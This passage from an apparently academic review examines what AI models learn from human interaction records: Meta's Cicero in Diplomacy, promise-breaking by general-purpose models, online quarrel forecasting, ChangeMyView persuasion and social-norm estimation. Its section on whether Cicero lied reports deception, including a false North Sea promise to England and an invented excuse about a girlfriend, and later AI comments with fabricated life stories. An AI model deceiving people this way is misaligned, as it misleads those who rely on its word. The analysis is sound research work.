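Here τ(a) is the probability the imitation model assigns to action *a*, given the board and the messages. Q(a) is the action's value to the player, and λ sets how closely the forecast follows the imitation model. The formula has the same form as the one for post-training in the previous section, with success in the game in place of human approval.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that England has promised to withdraw a fleet. The imitation model gives a 90% chance that England withdraws and a 10% chance that it attacks. If attacking is worth 3λ more to England than withdrawing, the chance of an attack becomes

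0.1 × e³ / (0.1 × e³ + 0.9) = 69%

Cicero predicted a betrayal when England would gain from one, without assessing whether England's message was a lie. It then chose its own best orders based on such predictions.

Cicero learned to estimate value by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human behavior. The researchers needed that penalty because an earlier system trained only against itself did poorly with people, whose conventions it had never learned. Most of Cicero's strategy thus came from planning, while imitation supplied its wording, the starting point for its forecasts and its intents for future turns. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or seemed likely to hurt Cicero's position.

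Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know that one of the players was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

### How much the messages contributed

Cicero could have won through good planning alone, with messages that did little more than avoid giving offense. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* by running 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Those three sent ordinary English in 60 games, statements about moves in another 60, and random messages from old games in the remaining 60.

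The best condition, statements about moves, added about 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), so the content of the messages made no detectable difference. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. However, copies of Cicero make similar forecasts without communicating, so their messages may have contained little new information.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them, but it filled 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. On average, it also held more supply centers than people did as each of the seven powers. The gap was widest for Austria, with which Cicero averaged 7.9 centers and people averaged 1.0.

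To measure persuasion, the researchers needed to know what players intended before they talked. People entered their planned orders at the start of each turn, and Cicero's intents were already available from its planning module. A language-processing program then extracted the moves that players promised or proposed in their messages. A commitment counted as broken if the sender promised a move but did not order it. A proposed move *a* counted as successful persuasion if

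*a* ∈ recipient's final orders and *a* ∉ recipient's initial plan

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people, and they broke more commitments. The persuasion figures are more reliable, because in a check of about 4,800 messages, 81% of the cases the program flagged as persuasion were correct, compared with only 51% of those it flagged as broken commitments. But the persuasion measure counts any change that matches a suggestion, even one the recipient would have made anyway.

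The human players knew that an AI was taking part, and they became good at spotting it. Some may have ignored Cicero's suggestions because they came from an AI. Meta (2022) had reported that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people, but those players did not know it was an AI. Its weaker persuasion in the later games may reflect distrust of AI as well as a lack of skill.

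### Whether Cicero lied

According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the design made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game transcripts and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend the North Sea against any invader, and told Germany once England was convinced. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a technical fault once took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it wrote that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

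Meta's team, posting online as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero may change its mind about its moves but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind cannot explain the North Sea promise, because Cicero had already planned the attack with Germany when it made the promise.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues chose striking examples and did not estimate how common they were. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted 53 broken commitments in 6,960 messages from Cicero to people. That rate is low per message but comes to about two per game, and a single well-timed betrayal can decide a game. Their program also checked only specific moves and looked back only one message, so it would miss a false alliance built over a long conversation.

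The two sides also mean different things by deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some goal other than truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions. Cicero's design could produce this pattern without any component that aims to deceive. Cicero recalculated its intents after every message, so each promise could match its plan when sent and still be false by the end of the turn. An intent was also only a list of orders, so it could not express a conditional promise, such as defending the North Sea *if* someone attacked it. One filter removed messages that would weaken Cicero's position, such as a warning to the victim of a planned attack, but a reassuring message could pass. This explanation is an inference from the design, and the North Sea promise may have had some other cause.

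The girlfriend excuse had nothing to do with moves, so the intents did not control it. It probably came from imitation, since the archive must contain many messages from players explaining why they had been away.

Even for human players, an ordinary game record doesn't show whether a broken promise was a lie or a change of plan. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov and colleagues had players mark each message they sent as true or false, and each message they received as believable or not, which produced about 17,000 labeled messages. The true-or-false label comes from the sender, the one person who knows the answer, at the time of writing. Comparing messages with orders instead would miss a lie about an alliance that involved no promised move, and would count a sincere promise as a lie if the player later broke it.

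Wongkamjan and colleagues used the same method in their games with Cicero. People labeled as lies 273 of their messages to Cicero (about 5%) and 45 of their messages to one another (about 2%). They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of other people's, although Cicero broke fewer commitments. Recipients caught five of the 45 lies between people, little better than the three or so they would have caught by flagging the same number of messages at random. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) similarly observes that typical players struggle to recognize an offer that is too good to be true, though skilled players learn to do so.

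If players in the middle of a conversation can barely spot lies, the messages may contain few signs of them. A model trained on an archive has one advantage over these players because it also learns from the orders that followed, but those orders cannot fully make up for the missing labels.

### One promise from two aims

Suppose Russia writes to Turkey, "I'll stay out of the Black Sea this year." Some Russian players would mean it, while others would want Turkey to leave its coast undefended. Both would write the same sentence, because a false promise works only if Turkey believes it.

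Two groups of players make the promise. In Group A, 30% are lying, and all the liars attack. The other 70% are sincere, but a fifth of them attack after Turkey builds a new fleet that alarms them. In total, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% attack. In Group B, nobody lies, but the players are more nervous, and 44% of them attack because of the new fleet.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Players who are lying when they promise | 30% | 0% |
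| Sincere players who attack after the new fleet | 20% | 44% |
| Attacks in the record | 44% | 44% |
| Attacks if Turkey builds no fleet | 30% | 0% |

The two groups leave identical records. A model trained on either would correctly predict an attack 44% of the time, but it could not be used to determine whether Turkey would be safe if it gave up the fleet. Games in which Turkey, for unrelated reasons, built no fleet would help, but more records of the same kind would not, as with the low offers for the bicycle.

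Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that one form of the problem remains even when an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They treat a person as a combination of a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behavior. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behavior π, where

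p(R) = π

For any given behavior and reward function, some planner would produce the one from the other. If Russia attacks Turkey, it may have wanted the Black Sea and planned well, wanted peace and panicked, or wanted to lose and planned very badly. If a planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit the behavior, so does *R* with every value reversed, paired with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever it is given.

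Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not help identify what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits can generate the behavior, and a few more lines of code can turn that behavior into a trivial explanation in which the person wants to do exactly these things and does them. The trivial explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest one available. A realistic explanation has to specify which actions were mistakes and how strong each bias is, which takes more information. Reversing all the aims in an explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so choosing by simplicity cannot even distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

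The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are longer is argued rather than proved. Armstrong and Mindermann call the result "no reason for despair". People regularly agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. A model with a few such assumptions might infer the rest from behavior. In Diplomacy, one reasonable assumption is that most players want supply centers.

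Language models may also pick up these assumptions from text, which is full of people stating their aims, accusing others of bad faith and making excuses. That would help a model interpret promises as people do, but part of its understanding would then come from what people write about motives rather than from the record of moves and promises. Predicting moves doesn't raise this problem, because a model can forecast Russia's next order without knowing what Russia wants.

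### Imitating people who knew more

The bicycle buyers who had phoned sellers beforehand knew something that was missing from the chat log. A model that imitates such people can make a further mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The record shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that the expert already knew where the prize was.

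A model trained on this record learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. As a prediction about the expert, this is perfect. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then expects the prize with certainty, because in its data an open box always contained one. The correct values are

p(prize | expert opens box 1) = 1

p(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

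The "do" marks an action that the model took itself, without the information the expert has. Ortega and colleagues call it a self-delusion when the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

The error can grow over a longer interaction. In another of their examples, an expert repeatedly chooses among five slot machines. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out 75% of the time, and the others 25%. Suppose an imitator happens to try machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should make it three times less confident in machine 3 relative to any other machine, since the best machine fails only a third as often as the rest. But if the imitator also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, that choice makes machine 3 six times more likely to be the best:

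(0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 2

The odds on machine 3 have doubled after a loss. In three sample runs, imitators that made this mistake tended to repeat their earlier choices, and two of the three settled mostly on a wrong machine. Imitators that learned only from the payouts settled on the best machine in all three runs.

In Diplomacy, people who write "Germany is with us" have usually spoken to Germany. A model might write the same sentence because it is common at that stage of a game, and then continue as though Germany had agreed. Cicero's excuse about being on the phone with its girlfriend has a similar origin, since many of the people who gave such excuses presumably had been on the phone. Bakhtin and colleagues report a milder version of the problem, in which one short or incoherent message from a language model makes more of them likely to follow.

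Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is small when the rest of the conversation reveals what the expert knew. Developers can also supply the missing information, as Cicero's did by giving its language model its intended orders as an input, so it did not have to guess its own plans from its earlier messages. Or they can let the model act during training and have an expert who knows the hidden facts show what they would have done in its place. Old records do not allow this, because the expert is no longer there to ask. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from records alone as an open problem.

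### General-purpose models at the board

Newer models can play Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, gave general-purpose models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Scores combined years survived, supply centers held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 40.6, while the weakest model averaged 29.4. The game's software rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

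The other players usually turned against a model as it gained territory, but o3 stayed on relatively good terms with them. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these good relations held o3 back, so they repeated the games for o3 and Kimi-K2 without messages. o3's lead grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. That fits their suspicion, but 20 games per condition is too few to be confident that the lead really changed.

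Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check whether four of the models kept their promises. The share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. These figures are not comparable with Cicero's, which count broken commitments per message. The four models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. The researchers see this as a sign that the models understand the strategic disadvantage of keeping a promise, because they tend to break the promises that would restrict them most.

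Incompetence would produce the same pattern. Support orders are hard to write correctly, and the models often got them wrong, whereas a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing. The checking method counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so it could not distinguish betrayal from a bungled order. Comparing each promise with the plans in the models' private diaries might help to separate the two.

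Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with basic instructions and nine of ten when told to attack more and hold its units in place less. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models' passive play may reflect a lack of text about Diplomacy strategy in their training data. The page of explicit advice either gave the model information it had not learned or prompted it to use what it had.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) tested what behavioral traces could add in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. They used a language model to label messages from webDiplomacy with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologizing and reassuring. Three small models wrote replies in 1,000 situations from real games, and their mix of tactics differed clearly from the human players'. The researchers then trained the models on 18,420 human messages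 from turns in which the sender's position improved.

This training brought the models closer to people, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. The gap remained widest for reassurance and personal thoughts (messages that reveal the sender's opinions or feelings). A compliment can follow a standard form, but good reassurance depends on knowing what the other player fears, which the record may not show. Measurement error may explain part of the gap for personal thoughts, since the labeling model was least reliable there.

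Li and colleagues did not test whether the trained models played better. Players who used more of each tactic tended to gain more supply centers, but they also wrote more overall, and players in strong positions may have more people to talk to. Selecting messages by success also mixes lies with honest agreements, because both can improve the sender's position and the archive doesn't label which messages are lies.

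## Forum disputes: quarrels and changed minds in public threads

The Diplomacy archive contains promises and moves but no reliable sign of what a player meant. Public forum threads are more complete in that they contain a person's argument, the reply to it and often a sign of how the exchange ended, such as an insult or an admission of a changed mind. Most of the research uses archives of Wikipedia's "talk pages", where editors argue about articles, and of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

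### How civil discussions turn hostile

In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) asked whether the first two comments in a discussion that starts civilly contain signs that it will end in a personal attack. They reconstructed about 50 million conversations from the edit history of Wikipedia's talk pages, then used a program that scores comments for hostility to find conversations that began calmly and turned nasty. Three paid online workers read each of these candidates, and all three agreed that the conversation ended in an attack on another participant in 14% of cases. The researchers kept only these conversations, and only if the attacker was one of the two people who began the conversation.

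Some subjects start more quarrels than others, so a program could score well just by recognizing politics or religion. To prevent this, the researchers paired each hostile conversation with one from the same talk page that stayed civil, choosing the closest in time if there were several. This left 1,270 conversations.

Direct opening comments, such as those that asked a blunt question or had a sentence starting with "you", came more often before attacks. Thanks, greetings and hedges such as "it seems" came more often before civil discussions. First replies with many second-person pronouns also tended to precede attacks, while those with sentences starting with "I" or "we" tended to precede civil discussions. When the eventual attacker spoke first, the other editor's reply also contained more second-person pronouns than usual, perhaps because that editor had sensed some aggression and was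 pushing back.

The test was to pick which of two conversations would turn hostile, given only the first comment and the reply in each. Random guessing would be right half the time. A simple statistical model was right 61.6% of the time using politeness cues and six types of opening that the researchers had extracted automatically. Adding the hostility scores raised this to 64.9%. When three volunteers judged each of 100 pairs, their majority choice was right 72% of the time.

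In this experiment, an explicit description of politeness predicted attacks better than word patterns learned from the conversations. The politeness cues, drawn largely from a published theory by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, gave 60.5% accuracy by themselves. A model that learned which words tended to precede attacks reached only 56.7%, though it had little data to learn from. The volunteers scored about ten points higher than the cues, so they must have noticed something that the researchers' version of the theory left out.

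### Forecasting a thread as it unfolds

A moderator who hopes to step in before an attack has a harder task, because the attack may come at any point or not at all. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, compared 13 models on this live version. After each comment, a model estimates the probability of a later attack and raises an alarm if the estimate passes a threshold *T*:

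p(attack | comments so far) > T

The most accurate model was Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters that the researchers had trained further on labeled threads. It correctly classified 69.2% of Wikipedia conversations and 71.0% of ChangeMyView threads, in test sets where half of the conversations ended in attacks. These figures are not comparable with the volunteers' 72%, because the volunteers saw only two comments from each conversation but could compare two conversations.

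Gemma 2 made little use of how a quarrel had developed. When Tran and colleagues showed it only the latest comment each time, its accuracy on ChangeMyView fell by just 2.3 points. It seems mainly to have learned to recognize tense comments.

Language models may contain more information about quarrels than their direct forecasts show. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, trained another open model, Mistral 7B, to continue online arguments. The model generated five possible continuations of each test conversation, a separate classifier forecast the outcome from each one, and the majority forecast was the final prediction. Given everything except the last comment, this method correctly forecast the outcome of 71.4% of Wikipedia conversations, compared with 64.5% when a version of Mistral forecast the outcome directly.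 GPT-4o, given four examples, was right 65.1% of the time and predicted far too many attacks.

The classifier had also trained on simulated conversations, which may explain part of the gain. Even so, the result resembles one from Lewis and colleagues' bargaining experiment, where planning with simulated replies drew on knowledge that the model's ordinary output did not use. Post-training can hide this knowledge further. The researchers had to train a special model because ordinary language models rarely write insults, even when an insult is the most likely next comment. But simulation did not help much early in a conversation. With only the first two comments, no version was right more than 57% of the time.

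People are about as accurate as the best of these models at live forecasting, but they make different mistakes. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers read ChangeMyView threads one comment at a time, choosing at each step to raise an alarm or reveal the next comment. Each volunteer judged ten threads in each of two rounds and learned after every thread whether they had been right. The table compares them with Gemma 2, which the researchers tested on a much larger set of threads.

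| Forecaster | Correct | False alarms in civil threads | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, first round | 62.2% | 24.4% | 48.9% |
| Volunteers, second round | 70.0% | 15.6% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 70.9% | 34.3% | 76.1% |
| Gemma 2, with simulated replies | 70.9% | 26.7% | 68.4% |
| Gemma 2, with a higher threshold | 70.0% | 26.7% | 66.8% |

On average, the volunteers raised alarms at moments that Gemma 2 rated less tense than the ones where it raised its own, so they were not just more cautious than the model. They were better at ignoring tension that was about to pass. By Gemma 2's estimates, tension fell immediately after 61% of its alarms but after only 24% of theirs.

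Kim and colleagues tried to give the model similar foresight. Before the system raised an alarm, a language model wrote ten possible next replies, and the system waited if more than seven were calm. This reduced false alarms, but raising the alarm threshold did too, and it caught almost as many attacks. However, the researchers chose that threshold using the test answers, which gave it an unfair advantage. Simulating one reply ahead captured only a little of what the volunteers were doing. Their sense of when a quarrel will calm down is a good candidate for tacit skill, although nine people and 84 threads are a small sample. Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and is small by current standards, so its errors do not show the limits of newer models.

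In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) used a language model to tag training comments with labels from a set of 50 "speech acts", such as complaining or criticizing. They then trained their forecasting models to recognize these acts as well as to predict attacks. This helped most when there were few training threads, or when the training and test threads came from different sites. People use different words when they quarrel on Wikipedia and on GitHub, a site for programmers, but they complain and criticize on both. Giving a forecaster explicit descriptions of social moves seems to make up for a shortage of training threads.

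In *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, Litchiowong (2026) studied 652 Wikipedia conversations and found that the difference between the two editors' wording fluctuated more in those that ended in attacks. The effect was small, with a standardized difference of 0.36. If the measure follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen hostile conversation would fluctuate more than a randomly chosen civil one about 60% of the time. Litchiowong measured this in hindsight, not as a forecast. Etiquette guides are unlikely to include this pattern, but a model trained on enough conversations could learn such patterns without anyone having described them.

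### What wins a delta

On ChangeMyView, people who post an opinion award a "delta" (Δ) to any reply that changes their view, and explain how it did so. The delta is an unusually good outcome label because it comes from the person who was persuaded and identifies the reply responsible. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) studied about 20,000 discussions from 2013 to 2015. Posters agree in advance that they may be wrong, yet persuasion failed in about 70% of cases.

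In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Early replies also did better among first-time users, so the advantage did not come only from experienced users replying sooner. Challengers who had a short back-and-forth with the poster succeeded more often, but of the roughly 3,000 who replied five times in one exchange, only one won a delta.

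To study wording, Tan and colleagues compared each successful line of argument with an unsuccessful one under the same post, choosing the one whose opening reply used the most similar vocabulary. Both had thus made roughly the same case to the same reader. The successful arguments were longer, included more links and used calmer language. The best predictor was how few of the post's words a reply repeated, measured as

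overlap = |A ∩ O| / |A|

Here A is the set of different content words in the reply (leaving out words such as "the" and "of"), and O is the same set for the original post. If a reply contains 50 different content words and 10 of them appear in the post, the overlap is 20%. That reply would be more likely to win than a similar one with an overlap of 40%.

A model that used several such measures picked the winner from two opening replies 65.1% of the time, in discussions outside its training data. Choosing the longer reply was right about 60% of the time. When the researchers cut the longer reply to the length of the shorter one, length no longer helped predict the winner, but the overlap measures worked almost as well as before.

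Most of these findings match the ordinary advice to answer promptly, give evidence, stay calm and say something new when arguing. A model could have learned it all from a guide to debating. Low overlap in wording may also reflect knowledge more than social skill, since a challenger who knows something the poster does not will naturally use different words.

### Model replies and human replies

OpenAI has used posts from ChangeMyView to test how persuasively its models write. As OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) explains, human raters saw a real post together with a reply from either a person or a model, and scored the reply from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these ratings. It defined a model's percentile as

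P(random model reply scores higher than random human reply)

Scores on this measure rose quickly. Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022, scored at the 38th percentile, and that o1-mini reached the 77th in September 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI placed GPT-4o and its o1 models at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. It concluded that o1 was about as persuasive as human writers but not better than the best of them. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* reports the same for that later model.

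A high percentile can reflect consistency more than excellence. Suppose every model reply scores 4, while 85% of human replies score 3 and the other 15% score 5. The model would be at the 85th percentile without ever matching the best human replies.

The raters' own opinions were also not at stake. They judged how persuasive a reply looked, but a reply that looks persuasive to an outsider may not change the mind of someone who has held the opposite view for years. Later experiments have put models in direct conversation with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive in such conversations than human experts.

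In 2025, ChangeMyView's moderators revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months. This field experiment could have measured persuasion with real deltas. The moderators objected that users had not consented to it, and some of the comments claimed experiences that no model has had, such as working as a trauma counselor. A draft paper reported that the AI comments won deltas several times as often as human comments did, but the researchers decided not to publish it after the protests. The result is therefore weak evidence, and even if it is correct, the invented life stories may explain part of it.

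### Facts and tactics

A model can be persuasive without having a feel for people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), chatbots discussed political issues with people under varied instructions. Chatbots told to provide as many facts and as much evidence as possible changed people's views more than those told to use psychological tactics, such as appealing to the listener's moral values. The density of factual claims accounted for much of the difference in persuasiveness between versions. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Inaccuracy carries little risk for the persuader in a single conversation, unlike in the repeated persuasion game, where a seller who misleads a buyer must face the same buyer again.

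These results fit Tan and colleagues' finding that replies with new content did best, and they weaken the case that persuasive success is a sign of tacit skill. People who argue with a stranger can usually recall only a few relevant facts, so they need to sense which one will matter to that person. A chatbot can produce dozens of claims in a minute, and one of them may address the listener's real doubt. It could have learned those claims from encyclopedias and news reports without reading any arguments between people.

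However, the experiment could test only tactics that the researchers could describe, because they had to write them into the instructions. A tacit sense of which fact to mention, and when, would not be among those tactics, but it might help explain why some fact-filled conversations worked better than others.

To separate persuasive skill from knowledge of facts, researchers could have a model and a group of skilled people argue using only the same short list of facts. Any remaining difference in persuasion would have to come from how they chose, ordered and worded those facts. Researchers could also compare a base model with one trained further on successful ChangeMyView replies. If the second model persuaded more people with the same facts, and a page of debating advice did not help the base model as much, that would be good evidence that the second model had learned skill from the replies.

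### What the archives leave out

Both archives contain only arguments that people were willing to have in public, where they may be writing for an audience as well as for each other. ChangeMyView threads don't show someone taking a colleague aside to spare their pride, and private talk between experts is missing too. A model trained on these threads would have many examples of open disagreement but few of the ways people avoid it.

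The archives also don't record whether people who stopped replying were convinced, bored or furious. *Changing Views* (2019) points out that an observer can tell which arguments persuaded someone only if that person says so. Tan and colleagues also had to exclude discussions whose posters had since deleted their accounts. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a view from qualifying it or conceding a good point, and argues that the delta, a yes-or-no award from one person, almost certainly understates the smaller shifts.

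A delta may also depend more on the topic or the poster's openness than on the reply. Tan and colleagues largely removed this problem by comparing replies under the same post, but a model trained simply to predict the archive doesn't make that comparison. Openness is also hard to detect. In a pilot test, people trying to pick which of two posters could be persuaded did no better than chance, and Tan and colleagues' best model for this ranked a persuadable poster above a resistant one only 54% of the time. If open-minded posters tend to attract a certain kind of argument, a model will overestimate how persuasive that argument is.

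Moderators shape the record of quarrels. On ChangeMyView, they remove rude comments, and researchers use these removals to label threads that ended in attacks, so a thread counts as civil if the moderators missed the insult. Tran and colleagues also excluded threads with comments deleted for other reasons, because those threads no longer showed what the participants had seen. A model trained on forum pages collected after moderators removed the rude comments will learn from the build-up to an insult but not from the insult itself. Wikipedia's edit history preserves much of what editors later remove, but the hostility scores that Zhang, Chang and colleagues used to find attacks may have missed subtle ones.

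The test sets also contain far more quarrels than real forums do. Half of their conversations end in attacks, whereas only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial. Suppose that 5% of a forum's threads end in an attack. Out of 1,000 threads, a model with Gemma 2's error rates would catch 38 of the 50 attacks but raise about 325 false alarms, so the share of its alarms that were correct would be

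38 / (38 + 325) ≈ 10%

With the volunteers' second-round error rates, 28 alarms (16%) would be correct and 148 would be false. The volunteers would catch fewer attacks than the model but interrupt less than half as many civil discussions.

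## Everyday norms: how well models judge what is appropriate

Social norms, the mostly unwritten rules about what is appropriate in a given situation, partly determine whether a blunt comment on Wikipedia starts a quarrel. Researchers can directly test how well a model knows these norms by asking it how people would rate an everyday act, such as laughing at a job interview. A group in Sweden ran this test for the United States and later for 90 societies. The models estimated Americans' average opinion very well but were poor at estimating how opinions differ between societies.

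### Estimating the American average

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or playing cards in church. They had ratings from 555 Americans, each of whom had judged 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four language models to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario. They then measured how far each model and each participant was from the actual averages:

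| Model | Average error, in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with answers rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The participants had to answer in whole numbers, so the last column is the fairer comparison. Even there, only two of the 555 people did better than GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025.

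However, the comparison favors the models because they were asked for the average, while the participants gave their own judgments. Suppose half of all Americans rate bringing a dog to a bar an 8 and the other half rate it a 4. The average is 6, so a model that answers 6 has no error, while every participant is two points off, even if they all know that opinion is evenly split.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They argue that people who rate an act's appropriateness are largely reporting what they think their society accepts, so each rating is also an estimate of the shared norm. This is plausible for shouting in church but less so for acts that people know they disagree about. Asking a new group to estimate the average rating would give a fair comparison.

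Models also learn from text by many people, which should help them with this task in particular. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2026) cites a description of them as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". Averaging many opinions cancels out the quirks that each participant's own judgments include. The results are good evidence that models can estimate an American consensus, but weak evidence that they have better social judgment than nearly all Americans.

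These results are also weak evidence about where the knowledge came from. Few etiquette guides discuss doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, so the models must have generalized, but they could have generalized from explicit advice about keeping quiet in church or staying out of other people's way. A simple rule might get most scenarios roughly right by adding how acceptable a behavior is in general to how permissive the situation is. As with the bargaining forecasts, the models would have to be more accurate than such a rule to suggest finer knowledge.

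### Errors that models share

Some of the models' errors were large. The table shows how far each model's estimate was above or below the participants' average.

| Scenario | Participants' average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
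| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that most of the models treated reading in church as a private distraction, whereas the participants thought of hymns and scripture. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but it is the least disruptive way to speak during a film. Novels and films may show couples kissing in movie theaters more often than real audiences welcome it. The researchers describe these explanations as speculative.

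When one model overrated a scenario, the others tended to overrate it too, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Some of this correlation arises because the researchers compared every model with the same human averages, which contain sampling error, but that error is too small to explain most of it. Similar training text is a more likely cause. Averaging the models' answers would not remove the errors they share.

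### Ninety societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 150 scenarios, combining 15 behaviors with 10 situations, each rated from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each scenario's average rating in each society.

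Within a typical society, the models' estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the survey. This looks like the American result repeated around the world, but a model could score almost as well by giving every society the same answers. The rating of scenario *s* in society *c* has two parts:

y_sc = m_s + d_sc

Here m_s is the scenario's average across all societies, and d_sc is how far society *c* departs from it. People in most societies agree about which scenarios are much worse than others, so a model that predicts only m_s will correlate highly with the judgments within each society. A model has to predict d_sc to capture how cultures differ.

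To test that, Eriksson and colleagues compared the model's estimates with the survey averages across societies, one scenario at a time. They measured the size of the differences between societies by dividing the standard deviation of the estimates by that of the survey averages, and the pattern, meaning which societies are more accepting than others, with a correlation. A model can get one right and the other wrong. If three societies depart from the average by −1, 0 and +1, estimates of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 have the right pattern but differences half as large, while estimates of +1, 0 and −1 have differences of the right size but reverse the pattern.

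The models did poorly on both. Their estimated differences averaged 43% to 49% of the measured size, and the correlation with the actual pattern averaged 0.23 to 0.33. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised these figures only to 47% to 54% and 0.26 to 0.40.

The comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia is especially clear because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so differences in translation cannot have affected the result. The researchers calculated how much the models' estimated difference between the two societies rose with the measured difference. A score of 1 would mean the models fully recovered the difference, and 0 would mean they recovered none of it. The four models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 when prompted in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. The survey did not ask respondents in Saudi Arabia about kissing, so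 this comparison leaves out the behavior on which the models generally did best.

The models' advantage over individual people also shrank. GPT-5 came closer to the average than 55% of respondents in a typical society, but this share ranged from 5% to 94% across societies. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 82% on average.

The survey is an imperfect benchmark because its samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. But students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation with the students' pattern only from 0.28, with the general prompt, to 0.30.

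### Why kissing is easier than talking

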